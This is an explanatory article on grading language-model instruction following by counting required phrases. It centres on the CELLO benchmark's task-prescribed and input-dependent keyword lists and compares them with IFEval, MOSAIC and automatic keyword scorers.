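# Scoring Instruction Following by the Required Phrases a Response Contains

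## Instructions, required phrases and the idea of coverage

Coverage scoring is a way to grade text written by a language model. Test builders list words and phrases that a good response should contain, such as a field name, a hashtag, a date or a person's name, and a program counts how many appear. Coverage is the number found divided by the number on the list. Test builders use this method to measure instruction following, which means whether a model does what a user asked under the conditions the user set.

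He, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Understand Real-World Complex Instructions?*, applied the method to long, complicated requests. Their benchmark (a fixed set of test items with a scoring procedure) is called CELLO, loosely abbreviated from "complex instruction understanding ability of large language models". The group, based mainly at Fudan University in Shanghai, presented it at the 2024 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. CELLO separates required phrases that come from the user's request from those that come from the material the user supplied with it.

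### The two parts of an instruction

An instruction to a chatbot generally consists of a task description, which is always present, and an input text, which is optional. The task description covers what to do and under what conditions. The input text is the material to work on, such as a news article, a table, a transcript or the earlier turns of the same conversation. A request for a birthday poem, for example, needs no input text.

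The running example is one of CELLO's own illustrations, which has both a task description and an input text. In the task description, a user asks for all the earthquake-related information in a news item and names five details: time, location, magnitude, depth of the epicenter and epicenter position. The user wants the result in JSON, a text format that stores labels and their values between braces. The input text is the news item, which cites the China Earthquake Networks Center and reports a magnitude 4.3 earthquake in Haicheng City, Liaoning Province, at 06:53 Beijing time on November 14, 2008. A good response would be a short record with the hour and date beside the label "time", Haicheng City beside "location", and so on.

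Either the task description or the input text can make an instruction hard. According to He and colleagues, four features complicate a task description: several tasks at once, restrictions on content, a fixed format, and limits on quantity. Four others complicate the input text, which may be very long, contain noise such as the false starts of a phone call, mix prose with structured data, or be spread over several turns of conversation. The relative length of the two parts varies widely. CELLO's planning instructions, which ask a model to choose the next step toward a goal, average 1,070 words of task description and 534 of input, while its question-answering instructions average 25 words of task description and 881 of input. The researchers gathered instructions from 90,000 user logs of their own chatbot, covering six months, and added prompts that specialists had written for practical projects.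 They then used GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, to vary the instructions and make the simple ones harder. The finished set has 523 instructions.

### Why open-ended responses are hard to grade

Exam-style benchmarks avoid most grading problems. For example, MMLU, a multiple-choice test, has an algebra question about the degree of a field extension, with the options 0, 4, 2 and 6. The answer is 4, and a program only has to compare the letter the model chose with the letter of that option.

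The earthquake instruction has no such letter. Two excellent responses could order the fields differently, or one could include the province in the location while the other leaves it out. One might add a field for the source of the report, which the user didn't request but would be unlikely to mind. A program that compared each response with a single model answer, character by character, would reject nearly all of them, good and bad.

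People can tell good responses from bad ones, but they are slow. A study by He and colleagues tested 34 models on 523 instructions, producing 17,782 responses. At two minutes a response, one reader would need almost 600 hours, and a careful study would use more than one reader. The work would also start again with every new model.

A model judge, meaning a language model that grades another model's response, removes most of that labor. It can also assess conditions that are hard to write as a rule, such as whether a reply sounds friendly. *WildIFEval* (2025) uses one. The benchmark contains about 77,000 tasks from real users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people try out and compare chatbots. Its builders split each task into its constraints, and the judge estimates what proportion of them a response fulfilled. He and colleagues decided against a judge because of bias, citing *Large Language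 Models Are Not Fair Evaluators* by Wang and colleagues (2023). Scores may also shift when the judge changes, even if the responses stay the same.

The other option is a constraint check, a program that decides whether a response meets a stated condition, such as containing a word or staying under a length limit. The check takes little compute and always gives the same response the same verdict. IFEval, a commonly used benchmark of instruction following, uses such checks for 25 types of condition, including keywords, length and punctuation. *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (2025) groups CELLO with IFEval because both test only objective conditions that a rule can verify. This makes the test reliable but narrower, since no simple rule can establish whether a summary has caught the point of an article.

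He and colleagues disliked the all-or-nothing automatic scoring of earlier benchmarks. Several benchmarks with complex instructions reported a pass rate, which counts a response as a failure unless it succeeds completely. Under this rule, a response to the earthquake instruction with four of the five details would fail, and so would a response that apologized and stopped. Smaller models failed nearly everything, so their scores bunched together near the bottom, which made it hard to tell which of two weak models was better.

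Coverage gives partial credit and lets a program do the grading. People decide on the lists of phrases once, before any model is tested, so grading a thirty-fifth model takes hardly more work than grading the first.

### The four criteria of CELLO

He et al. worked backward from the mistakes that models commonly make, which they illustrate with a conversation about coffee. A user asks for a table of five coffee brands with the characteristics and flavors of each, and the chatbot supplies one that includes Starbucks and Nestlé. The user then asks it to add the origin of each brand. A model might reply in ordinary sentences instead of a table, return the table without an origin column, or stop after a single row. It might also produce a well-formatted table with origins that begins with Blue Mountain, a coffee that was not in the original table.

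CELLO has a criterion for each of these mistakes. The table below shows what the four criteria look for in the two examples.

| Criterion | What it concerns | Earthquake news | Coffee table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count limit | Number of words, sentences or items | No limit set | Five rows |
| Answer format | Structure of the response | Readable as JSON; contains the opening and closing braces | Contains vertical bars, hyphens and line breaks |
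| Task-prescribed phrases | Content that the task description demands | "time", "location", "magnitude" and others | "Origin" |
| Input-dependent query | Faithfulness to the input text | "06:53", "November 14, 2008" | "Starbucks", "Brand" |

Three of the four rows, all but the count limit, rely partly on lists of required phrases, which CELLO calls scoring keywords. The format criterion, for example, gives some credit for having the braces even when a program cannot read the response as JSON.

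Few instructions call for all four criteria. The input-dependent criterion applies to 414 of the 523 instructions, the task-prescribed criterion to 239, answer format to 217 and count limit to 108. The input-dependent criterion is the only one for the 197 instructions that ask for a summary or an answer to a question about a document. A model's grade on those tasks therefore depends only on whether its response contains certain words from the document, apart from a deduction for copying too much of it.

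### Phrases the user states and phrases the input implies

The last two rows of the table both concern content and are easy to confuse, because a program checks both by searching the response for words on a list. He and colleagues separate them by the information each relies on. Task-prescribed phrases express constraints that the user states outright, while input-dependent phrases express constraints that follow from the input text.

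In the earthquake example, the user names time, location and magnitude, so those words go on the task-prescribed list. The article gives the time of the earthquake as 06:53, so a correct response should contain "06:53" even though the user didn't tell the model to write it. That puts "06:53" on the input-dependent list, along with "November 14, 2008", which is there for the same reason.

It helps to imagine a different article under the same request, say a report of an earthquake in Chile. The task-prescribed list would stay exactly as it was, and all of the input-dependent list would have to change. Someone could draw up the first list without ever opening the article. To draw up the second, someone has to carry out the task, at least in part, and know what the right answer is. (For CELLO, GPT-4 proposed phrases of both kinds and human annotators checked them.)

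The division depends on where a phrase comes from, regardless of what kind of word it is. "Time" and "Brand" are both field labels. "Time" is task-prescribed because it appears in the request that the model has to answer. "Brand" is input-dependent because it appears in the table from earlier in the conversation, and CELLO treats the conversation so far as input text. The user asked for a column of brands in a previous turn. In the latest turn, the user mentions only the origin, so the model has to infer that it should keep the existing columns.

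Scoring the two lists separately makes a low score more informative. Suppose the task-prescribed phrases are "time", "location" and "magnitude", and the input-dependent phrases are "06:53" and "November 14, 2008". A response that reads "time: 06:53, magnitude: 4.3" contains two of the three task-prescribed phrases and one of the two input-dependent phrases, so its coverage is 0.67 on the first list and 0.5 on the second. Another response might include all three labels but give the wrong hour and date. It would score 1 on the first list and 0 on the second, because the model followed the requested format but got the article's details wrong. A single pass-or-fail score would mark both responses as failures.

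### Older uses of required words

The practice of counting required words predates chatbots. Researchers in lexically constrained text generation build systems that must include given words in their output, such as a client's terminology in a translation or a set of keywords in a poem. Gârbacea and Mei (2022), in *Why is constrained neural language generation particularly challenging?*, survey this field and define a constraint as a testable statement about the output and a condition as a testable statement about the input. In question answering, evaluators have long graded systems against answer keys, which list the short facts that a complete answer should include. CELLO's task-prescribed phrases resemble the required words in constrained generation, since the system is given them. Its input-dependent phrases are closer to the entries in an answer key because they stand for facts that the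 system has to find.

### From coverage to comprehension

In He and colleagues' account of coverage, the more task-prescribed phrases a response contains, the better the model follows complex instructions, and the more input-dependent phrases it contains, the higher the quality of the response. They describe the benchmark as a test of understanding.

That is a lot to infer from a count of words. In the earthquake example, every phrase on both lists already appears in the request or the article. A response containing only the labels "time", "location" and "magnitude" would have complete task-prescribed coverage. A response that pasted in the whole article would contain the hour and the date without having extracted anything, which is why CELLO penalizes copying. The count can also miss correct answers. "6:53 a.m. on 14 November 2008" is a good answer, but a program that looks for the exact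 strings on the list would find neither the hour nor the date.

Coverage probably still has some connection to comprehension, since a model that had misread the article would often get the date wrong, and one that ignored the request would often leave out the labels. It is harder to say how strong the connection is, or whether it holds once developers start training models to score well. Gârbacea and Mei observe that a program can verify whether a text satisfies a constraint, but that measuring how far it does so is usually hard, and judging this jointly with relevance or coherence is harder still. Coverage gives a number for the extent but leaves out relevance and coherence, so it is unclear how much a high score reflects understanding of the instruction and how much it reflects only the presence of the right words.

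## How the required phrases are chosen

A coverage score depends on the list of required phrases as much as on the response. For example, if the list omits the date of an earthquake, a model that gets the date wrong loses no points. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, drafted most of CELLO's lists, and people corrected the drafts. Some newer tools take their words directly from the input, with no people involved.

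### CELLO's annotation procedure

He et al. prepared the format lists by hand. Annotators wrote down the marks that each format requires, such as the braces in JSON.

For the task-prescribed phrases, GPT-4 read the task description and extracted the key phrases related to the task's goal, such as keywords and function names. In the earthquake example, it only has to copy the names of the five details.

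To choose the input-dependent phrases, GPT-4 first answered the whole instruction, then listed the keywords in its answer that were relevant to the input text. For the earthquake article, it would write a JSON record and pick out items like "06:53" and "November 14, 2008".

The main text of the CELLO paper describes these phrases as extracted from the input text, and only the appendix mentions the intermediate step of using GPT-4's answer. This step makes no difference for "06:53", since that time is in both the article and the answer. But if GPT-4 left out a fact from the article, a list based on its answer will start without that fact, while someone extracting phrases directly from the article might include it.

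Three annotators then checked the drafts and added phrases they thought were missing. A phrase stayed if at least two of the three agreed on it. Otherwise only the phrase was removed, so an instruction can remain in CELLO with a shortened list. The same majority rule applied to count limits and to whether a program must be able to read the response as JSON or another format, but a disagreement about either of these removed the whole instruction. He and colleagues don't report how many phrases the annotators removed or added, so it's hard to know how far the final lists differ from GPT-4's drafts.

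### Which tasks have which phrases

The table shows how the two kinds of phrase are distributed across CELLO's tasks. Meta-prompts are long prompts that specialists write to make a model produce data, and structured input is material such as tables, code or JSON.

| Task | Instructions | With task-prescribed phrases | With input-dependent phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information extraction | 49 | 35 | 49 |
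| Planning | 52 | 46 | 48 |
| Meta-prompts | 20 | 15 | 6 |
| Brainstorming, one turn | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| Writing, one turn | 23 | 23 | 2 |
| Keyword extraction | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Question answering | 89 | 0 | 89 |
| Summarization | 108 | 0 | 108 |
| Structured input | 38 | 0 | 38 |
| Brainstorming, several turns | 52 | 50 | 10 |
| Writing, several turns | 57 | 35 | 48 |
| All | 523 | 239 | 414 |

Question answering, summarization and structured input account for 235 of the 414 instructions with input-dependent phrases, and no instruction in these three categories has task-prescribed phrases. All 43 one-turn writing and brainstorming instructions have task-prescribed phrases, but only three have input-dependent ones, since a request for ideas or a caption rarely comes with a text that the response must be faithful to. The counts imply that between 130 and 150 instructions have both kinds of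 phrase.

A model's average scores on the two kinds of phrase therefore come from rather different sets of tasks. A model that does better on task-prescribed phrases than on input-dependent ones may be better at obeying requests than at reading documents, or it may just be better at writing captions than at summarizing phone calls. Separating these explanations would require comparing the two scores on the 130 to 150 instructions that have both lists.

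### What a match proves

Sometimes the required phrase is something the user explicitly asked for. CELLO's writing tasks have many such cases. To make simple writing requests harder, He and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo a prompt that includes a request for an Instagram caption for a photo of the user and a dog playing at the beach. The prompt tells the model to add specific demands, such as keywords, hashtags and web links, and to avoid subjective ones. Suppose the resulting instruction asks for the hashtag "#beachdog". If a program finds "#beachdog" in the caption, the caption fully meets that demand, even if it is dull.

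This works well partly because the researchers designed the demands so that a program could check them. If a user asks for the caption to sound more affectionate, no list of phrases would be enough to tell whether the model met that demand.

In other cases, the phrase is only evidence that the response does what the user wants. Someone who asks for a summary of the earthquake article wants to know when the earthquake happened. If the summary contains "November 14, 2008", it probably gives the right date. But a summary could also say that the China Earthquake Networks Center issued its report on November 14, 2008, a week after the earthquake. That summary contains the phrase but gets the date of the earthquake wrong. Scoring by the phrase therefore assumes that when models include the date, they usually give it as the date of the earthquake.

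In a planning task, the name of the correct function can serve as a required phrase. One of CELLO's sample instructions asks a model to find the area of a triangle with four tools: inputTriangleSides, calculateSemiPerimeter, calculateArea and displayArea. The record of earlier steps shows that the sides are 5, 12 and 13 and that half the perimeter is 15. The model has to choose the next command, which should be calculateArea. A response containing "calculateArea" has probably made the right choice. However, a response could also contain that name if it chose displayArea and mentioned that calculateArea could wait, or if it called calculateArea with 30 instead of 15.

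All four function names are in the task description, so they are task-prescribed by CELLO's definition. Listing all four would be a mistake, though, because a correct response might name only calculateArea and would then get a coverage of 0.25. Whoever prepares the list therefore has to work out the next step of the calculation. Someone can draw up a task-prescribed list of hashtags or field labels without doing the task, but not a list for a plan.

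There are also exceptions in the other direction. Some of the structured-input instructions ask a model to retrieve the entries that meet a certain condition. The required phrases come from the input text, but the exact string is nearly the whole answer, so a match is strong evidence that the model followed the instruction, as long as it didn't also return entries that fail the condition.

A match is probably the weakest evidence of a correct response in question answering. He and colleagues generated more varied questions about a text by prompting for ones whose answers a reader has to infer because the text doesn't state them explicitly. For the earthquake article, one such question might be whether the earthquake struck before seven in the morning. The answer is "yes", and the obvious phrase to require from the input is "06:53", but both "Yes, it struck at 06:53" and "No, it struck at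 06:53" contain it. An annotator could add "yes" to the list, but that word isn't in the article, and GPT-4's instructions were to list keywords relevant to the input text.

### Whether GPT-4's drafts favor GPT-4

GPT-4 drafted the input-dependent lists from its own answers, and it also ranked first among the 34 models tested. That ranking may well be accurate, but lists based on its answers could favor GPT-4, because it is likely to mention the same facts again when tested and to word them the same way.

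The room for this depends on the task. In the earthquake example, the user names the five details, so every good response will contain much the same facts. A summary leaves more choice. For example, a long phone call between a customer and a support agent might contain ten facts worth reporting. If GPT-4's summary mentions five and another model's equally good summary mentions the other five, the second summary would score zero against a list made from GPT-4's. Real summaries would overlap more than that, but the effect would probably be largest on the 108 summarization instructions. He and colleagues didn't test for it. A direct test would be to have another model draft the lists and see whether the ranking changes.

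Studies of other benchmarks have found that models do better on tests they wrote themselves. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write tests of mathematics and language understanding and then take each other's tests. Since some tests were harder than others, they divided each model's accuracy by the group's average accuracy. On average, this ratio was 0.103 higher on a model's own mathematics test than on benchmarks written by humans, and 0.058 higher on its own language test.

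Yuan and colleagues then looked for the cause by changing one element at a time. When a model only rephrased questions written by humans, its ratio rose by about 0.02 in mathematics. The rise was also about 0.02 when the model wrote the questions but not the answer key, with OpenAI's o3-mini in place of the human annotators. When it wrote only the answer key, the rise was 0.092. A model that makes a mistake while writing the key tends to make it again while taking the test, and the program then marks the mistake as correct. The researchers estimate that wrong keys account for 67% of the bias in mathematics and 80% in language understanding.

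This is fairly reassuring about CELLO, because wrong keys are the errors human annotators can most easily catch. If GPT-4 misread the hour as 08:53, anyone with the article open could see it. But each test question in this study had one correct answer, so a model could not favor its own selection of facts. The study therefore provides little evidence about summaries.

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, studied translation, where several answers can be good. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write texts, translate them and grade all the translations. Averaged over four languages translated into English, each model ranked itself first. Some of this bias remained when an independent metric did the grading, which is closer to CELLO, where a program counts the phrases. The bias was strongest for languages with little training text, such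 as Bemba and Aymara. In a second experiment, with open-ended chatbot prompts, Xu and colleagues describe the bias as near zero in English and Korean.

The figures for GPT-4.1 don't quite fit that pattern. It ranked itself about 0.2 places higher than the other two models ranked it in English and Korean, and 0.22 places higher in Bemba. The difference is modest, with only three models to rank, but it gives little reason to assume that an OpenAI model is free of this bias in languages it knows well, such as the Chinese and English of CELLO's texts.

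### What the annotators can and cannot correct

The annotators can remove wrong facts, irrelevant phrases, and phrases that only one of them considers necessary. The majority rule makes them less likely to correct GPT-4's choice of facts. If each annotator independently has an 80% chance of keeping a reasonable phrase from the draft, the chance that at least two of the three keep it is about 90%. If GPT-4 left out an equally good phrase, and each annotator has a 30% chance of noticing and adding it, the chance that at least two do so is only about 22%. These percentages are invented, but the asymmetry will appear whenever people find it easier to approve a phrase than to think of one. The asymmetry is greater if two annotators add the same fact in different words, such as "Liaoning" and "northeast China", and nobody counts that as agreement.

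Wording is also hard to correct. Suppose the article reports no casualties and GPT-4 lists "no one was hurt" as a required phrase. An annotator who checks the phrase against the article will find it true and may well leave it alone. A response that uses the article's words would then miss the phrase. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in translation work at Amazon. Editors there correct a machine's draft instead of translating from scratch, so the corrected text keeps much of the draft's vocabulary and sentence structure. A newer system can then produce a better translation but score lower because it departs from the corrected text. The researchers decided not to use metrics that compare translations with the edited versions.

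Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, objects to having people review a model's proposals. Someone who sees the machine's answer before forming an opinion tends to accept it, an effect known as anchoring, and under time pressure reviewers can end up approving proposals without checking them. Dietz also argues that letting a model propose the facts weakens the protection against circular evaluation. In her prototype, a person first reads some responses in random order, without knowing which systems wrote them, and highlights or notes what matters, such as a rise in crime linked to the popularity of avocados. A model then turns the note into a clearly worded question, but it may not suggest facts of its own.

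Dietz relies on earlier research into anchoring and doesn't compare her lists with model-drafted ones. She acknowledges that people working without help get tired and miss details, so a list written entirely by hand can have gaps too.

There is some evidence that reviewers can do more than simply approve a model's draft. Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues (2024), in *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, describe how assessors at NIST, the US standards agency, edited lists of key facts drafted by a model. The assessors could add, delete or combine facts while consulting the relevant documents, and spent about an hour on each topic. Pradeep and colleagues take this as a sign of careful work, and it probably is, but it doesn't show which facts the assessors would have chosen without the draft.

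That procedure had the model draft more facts than needed, 30 for each topic, without indicating their importance. Drafting too many seems worth copying because people delete more easily than they add, so a long draft leaves them less to think of on their own. CELLO's procedure started from a single answer, which is likely to contain fewer facts.

In a later study by the same group, *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues, 2025), a model and NIST assessors each judged which responses supported which facts. They agreed on "support" or "no support" in 71.4% of cases when a model had drafted the list of facts and people had edited it, and in 76.1% when people had written the list. A model's draft therefore didn't noticeably bring their judgments closer together. This comparison covers only how facts are matched to responses, so it doesn't show whether a drafting model's choice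 of facts favors its own responses.

As another remedy, Yuan and colleagues suggest using several models. In their system, models rephrase each other's questions and compare their answers before settling on an answer key, and tests with less apparent bias get more weight. The average correlation with human-made benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833. CELLO could similarly have several models answer each instruction, then give annotators the combined keywords to check. The annotators would then be more likely to see a fact that GPT-4 omitted.

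### Taking the words from the input automatically

A developer who monitors a chatbot in daily use can't have annotators list required phrases for every message, so some tools build the list automatically when they score a response. *Keyword coverage scorer* describes one such tool in Mastra, a toolkit for building AI agents. The program takes the user's input, drops common words such as "the" and "and", and treats the remaining words as keywords. It does the same with the response, then divides the number of matched keywords by the total. The developer doesn't set any options.

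This avoids the bias of a drafting model, since no model answers the question first, but the program also doesn't judge which words matter. Mastra's worked examples include the input "TypeScript offers interfaces, generics, and type inference", for which the program counts six keywords, so "offers" must be one of them. A response stating that TypeScript has interfaces, generics and type inference would miss one keyword and score 0.83, although it leaves out nothing of substance. A response that kept "offers" but left out "generics" would get the same score.

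The program counts ten keywords in another example, a sentence about what machine learning models require. That total includes "require" and means that "machine" and "learning" count separately, even though the documentation lists "machine learning" as a term the program keeps together.

The effect is larger when the input contains a document and the user wants only part of it. Suppose a program of this kind builds its list from the following sentence:

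"The China Earthquake Networks Center reported that a magnitude 4.3 earthquake hit Haicheng City at 06:53."

Dropping the common words and the repeated "earthquake" leaves 11 keywords: China, earthquake, networks, center, reported, magnitude, 4.3, hit, Haicheng, city and 06:53. The user wants to know how strong the earthquake was and when it struck. The response "4.3, at 06:53" answers both questions but contains only two of the 11 keywords, so it scores 0.18. The response "The China Earthquake Networks Center reported that an earthquake hit Haicheng City" answers neither but contains eight, so it scores 0.73. If the list contained only "4.3" and "06:53", the first response would score 1 and the second 0.

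Settings can make this worse. npm's *Keyword Extractor*, a small library that removes common words, has an option to remove digits, which would give the correct response above a score of zero. In the library's own example, a news sentence about President Obama facing a defeat in Congress, the extracted words include "woke" and "facing" alongside "Obama" and "defeat". Mastra's evaluation package uses this library, according to DepScope's *@mastra/evals*, though the listing doesn't show which scorers use it or with what settings.

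Automatic extraction may still be useful when the user wants the response to keep most of the input, as in a light edit of a paragraph or a translation of a product description that has to keep every brand name. For questions and short summaries, it mostly rewards responses for repeating the input.

### List length, equal weights and omitted facts

Even when a list has been carefully checked, its length is one of the choices that affect the score. Each phrase on a list of two is worth half the score for that instruction, so a response can only get 0, 0.5 or 1. On a list of ten, each phrase is worth a tenth. CELLO averages over instructions, so a phrase on the shorter list has five times as much influence on a model's overall result, though there is no reason to think it is five times as important.

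Every phrase in a list counts equally. If an annotator enters "Haicheng City, Liaoning Province" as two phrases instead of one, the location gets two shares of the score and the time of the earthquake counts for relatively less, even if the annotator never decided that location matters more. For this reason, some evaluators of question answering sort facts by importance, and Dietz's prototype also has a category for information that a response should avoid.

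CELLO's lists have no such category, so facts outside the list don't affect the score. If the list omits the earthquake's depth, a response with the correct depth gets no credit for it, and a response with an invented depth isn't penalized. A longer list would catch more of these errors, but it can also penalize a summary for being short. A two-sentence summary that gives the main point of a phone call will miss most of a list of 15 details, even if the user would have preferred that summary.

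A phrase can also be true and relevant without helping to compare models. Nearly every response to the earthquake instruction will contain the word "earthquake", so listing it raises nearly all the scores without separating them. A very long phrase has the opposite problem, because hardly any response will contain it word for word. Dietz's prototype addresses this by showing annotators which responses match a fact while they are still wording it, so they can make it broader or narrower. The CELLO paper doesn't describe trying out its phrases this way.

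## How a response is matched and scored

To grade a response, a program checks which required phrases it contains, then converts the number found into a score. The choices made in each step can change a model's score even when its responses stay the same.

### The coverage formula

He and colleagues define coverage as

coverage = N(a, l) / |l|

where a is the response, l is the list of required phrases, |l| is the number of phrases on the list, and N(a, l) is the number of them found in the response. The result lies between 0 and 1.

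CELLO applies this formula to three of its criteria. For task-prescribed phrases, coverage is the whole score. For input-dependent phrases, CELLO multiplies coverage by a factor that falls as the response copies more of the input text. For answer format, CELLO averages two scores. One is the coverage of marks such as braces, and the other is 1 if a program can read the response in the requested format, such as JSON, and 0 if it can't. A JSON record with both braces but a missing comma would get 0.5 for format.

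The count limit also gives partial credit, although it involves no phrases. If the limit is 100 words and a response has 125, the score is 100/125, or 0.8.

He and colleagues don't state how the criteria combine into one score when an instruction has several, though a simple average would be the natural choice. Their results do show that task scores are averaged within each of two groups, and the two group averages are then averaged. GPT-4, for example, scored 0.784 on tasks with complex descriptions and 0.861 on tasks with complex input, for an overall score of 0.822. The 15 keyword-extraction instructions therefore have the same total weight as the 108 summarization instructions, so a single keyword-extraction instruction affects the overall score about seven times as much as a single summarization instruction.

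### The earthquake example with numbers

Suppose the task-prescribed list for the earthquake instruction has five field names: "time", "location", "magnitude", "depth" and "position". (The lists and the depth in this example are invented.) A response that leaves out "position" contains four of the five, so its coverage is 0.8. Under an all-or-nothing rule, it would score 0.

Suppose the input-dependent list has six phrases: "06:53", "November 14, 2008", "Haicheng City", "Liaoning Province", "4.3" and "10 kilometers". A response gives all six facts correctly but writes the date as "2008-11-14" and the time as "6:53 a.m." An exact-match program finds only four of the six phrases, so coverage is 0.67. Another response uses the article's formats but gets the time and date wrong, giving "08:53" and "November 15, 2008". Its coverage is also 0.67, although the first response has no errors.

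### Deciding whether a phrase is present

He et al. describe N as the number of phrases a response covers, which suggests that a phrase counts once however often it appears. Some other tests count repeats. One prompt from IFBench, a harder successor to IFEval, requires "kaleidoscope" once, "nebula" twice, "whisper" three times, "labyrinth" five times and "paradox" seven times (reproduced in the documentation of EvalScope, a toolkit for running benchmarks). A response that used each word once would have full coverage but fail that test.

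The CELLO paper doesn't specify whether matching is case-sensitive, which could greatly affect scores. If a model labels its fields "Time", "Location" and so on, its task-prescribed coverage is 1 when the program ignores case and 0 when it doesn't. Mastra's scorer ignores case, so "JavaScript" matches "javascript". Ignoring case is sensible for field labels but risky for function names, since many programming languages treat "calculateArea" and "calculatearea" as different functions. Users sometimes care about case as well. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an email that must contain the keyword "demo" in lowercase.

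The program also needs a rule for where a phrase begins and ends and how much it may vary. The simplest rule is a substring match, which looks for the same sequence of characters anywhere in the response and so can find a short word inside a longer one. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MOSAIC, a benchmark in which models write marketing emails and similar texts under up to 20 conditions. One condition is to use certain keywords, and the possible keywords for a news-streaming service include "live", which a substring match would find in "delivers".

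A whole-word match requires a space, punctuation mark or other boundary on each side of a phrase, so it doesn't count a phrase found inside a longer word. It also rejects "earthquakes" when the list has "earthquake", though a substring match would accept it. Whole-word matching is harder to apply to Chinese, which has no spaces between words, so a program has to divide the text into words first and may divide it in the wrong place.

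Stemming deals with changed endings by cutting them off before the comparison. For example, MOSAIC's keywords for a fitness monitor include "tracking", while the product description given to the model says the device "tracks" steps. Stemming reduces both words to "track". A related method, lemmatization, looks up the dictionary form, so it can also match "struck" with "strike". Neither method helps with dates and times.

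A regular expression is a pattern that describes a set of strings. To match the time of the earthquake, someone could write a pattern for "6:53" with an optional zero in front. It would accept both "06:53" and "6:53 a.m.", but it would also accept "16:53", which is ten hours later, unless the pattern required a boundary at the start.

Fuzzy matching accepts any string that a few single-character changes would turn into the required phrase. This is useful for misspelled names but works poorly for numbers. If the required phrase is "06:53", a tolerance of one change accepts "6:53", but it also accepts "08:53", which is the wrong hour. The same tolerance would reject "2008-11-14" when the required phrase is "November 14, 2008", because the two are 15 changes apart even though they give the same date.

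| Matching rule | Correct wording it can reject | Wrong wording it can accept |
|---|---|---|
| Substring | "tracks" for "tracking" | "delivers" for "live" |
| Whole word | "earthquakes" for "earthquake" | "06:53 p.m." for "06:53" |
| Stemming | "tremor" for "earthquake" | "universe" for "university" |
| Regular expression | Any form the pattern's writer didn't foresee | "16:53" for "6:53" with an optional zero |
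| Fuzzy match | "2008-11-14" for "November 14, 2008" | "08:53" for "06:53" |

No rule in the table is best for every phrase. A hashtag needs an exact match, a topic word needs stemming, and a time needs a carefully written pattern. A benchmark that applies one rule to its whole list will make some of these errors, and it helps readers if its builders say which rule they used.

### Partial credit and pass-or-fail checks

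IFEval scores keywords more strictly than CELLO. Its 541 prompts, from Zhou, Lu and colleagues' *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023), each contain one or more checkable instructions. Four of the 25 instruction types concern keywords or letters: include certain keywords, use a word a given number of times, avoid certain words, and use a letter a given number of times. Each instruction is scored as either followed or not, so a response with only four of five required keywords fails that instruction.

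MOSAIC falls between the two. Its program calculates the fraction of required keywords that appear in the response, as coverage does, then passes the response if that fraction is at least 0.5 and fails it otherwise. The table shows how each method would score a response to an instruction with five keywords.

| Keywords found | Coverage | MOSAIC | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
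| 3 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The seven models that Purpura and colleagues tested passed the keyword condition at rates from 0.88 (a small DeepSeek-R1 model) to 0.99 (Gemini 2.5 Flash). A response passes if it contains at least half of its keywords, so a rate of 0.99 means that 99% of responses met that threshold, not that they contained 99% of their keywords. MOSAIC is stricter about special markers at the beginning or end of a text, which must match exactly and appear in the right place.

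Whether partial credit is appropriate depends on what the response is for. If a program will store the earthquake record in a database that requires all five fields, a record with four is useless and a score of 0.8 is too generous. A person would probably find the four-field record nearly as good as a complete one. Averaging partial scores can also hide how a model fails. A model that always supplies four of the five fields has the same average coverage, 0.8, as one that supplies all five in 80% of its responses and none in the rest, but the first has a pass rate of 0% and the second 80%.

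Under IFEval's strict scoring, a program checks the response as written. Under loose scoring, it also checks altered copies and passes the response if any version passes. The program makes these copies by removing the asterisks that mark bold or italic text, deleting the first line, deleting the last line, or any combination of these, which gives eight versions including the original. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an email that must end with "P.S. I do like the cake". If a model puts that sentence in bold, the response fails the strict check because of the asterisks but passes the loose one. Deleting the first line allows for openings like "Sure, here it is:".

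Loose scoring can pass responses that should fail. Zhou and colleagues mention a response that breaks a word limit but meets it once its first line is removed. The same could happen if a forbidden word appears only in the first line. None of the eight versions changes any wording, so loose scoring would not help with "2008-11-14".

Switching between strict and loose scoring can change a score as much as switching between two models. The *Sabiá-3 Technical Report* (2024) lists GPT-4o at 83.7% strict and 88.4% loose, and the smaller GPT-4o Mini at 81.0% strict and 83.9% loose. GPT-4o Mini's loose score is slightly higher than GPT-4o's strict score.

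IFEval also reports two accuracy scores. Prompt-level accuracy is the percentage of prompts for which the response followed every instruction, while instruction-level accuracy is the percentage of instructions followed across all prompts. If a model follows the only instruction in one prompt and two of the three in another, its prompt-level accuracy is 1/2 and its instruction-level accuracy is 3/4. In the original tests, GPT-4's strict scores were 76.9% by prompt and 83.6% by instruction. PaLM 2 S, a weaker Google model, had a wider gap, scoring 43.1% and 55.8%.

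Instruction-level accuracy gives a kind of partial credit, but how much depends on how the test builder divides the request into instructions. If the five earthquake fields are keywords in a single instruction, a response with four of them scores zero. If each field is a separate instruction, the same response scores four out of five, as it would under coverage.

Each model has four IFEval scores, a strict and a loose one at each of the two levels, and researchers don't all report the same ones. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) reports the two strict scores. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) averages all four and describes this as the standard protocol. The original GPT-4's four scores range from 76.9% to 85.4% and average 81.3%, so a difference of a few points between two papers may come only from the choice of score.

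### Correct answers that matching rejects

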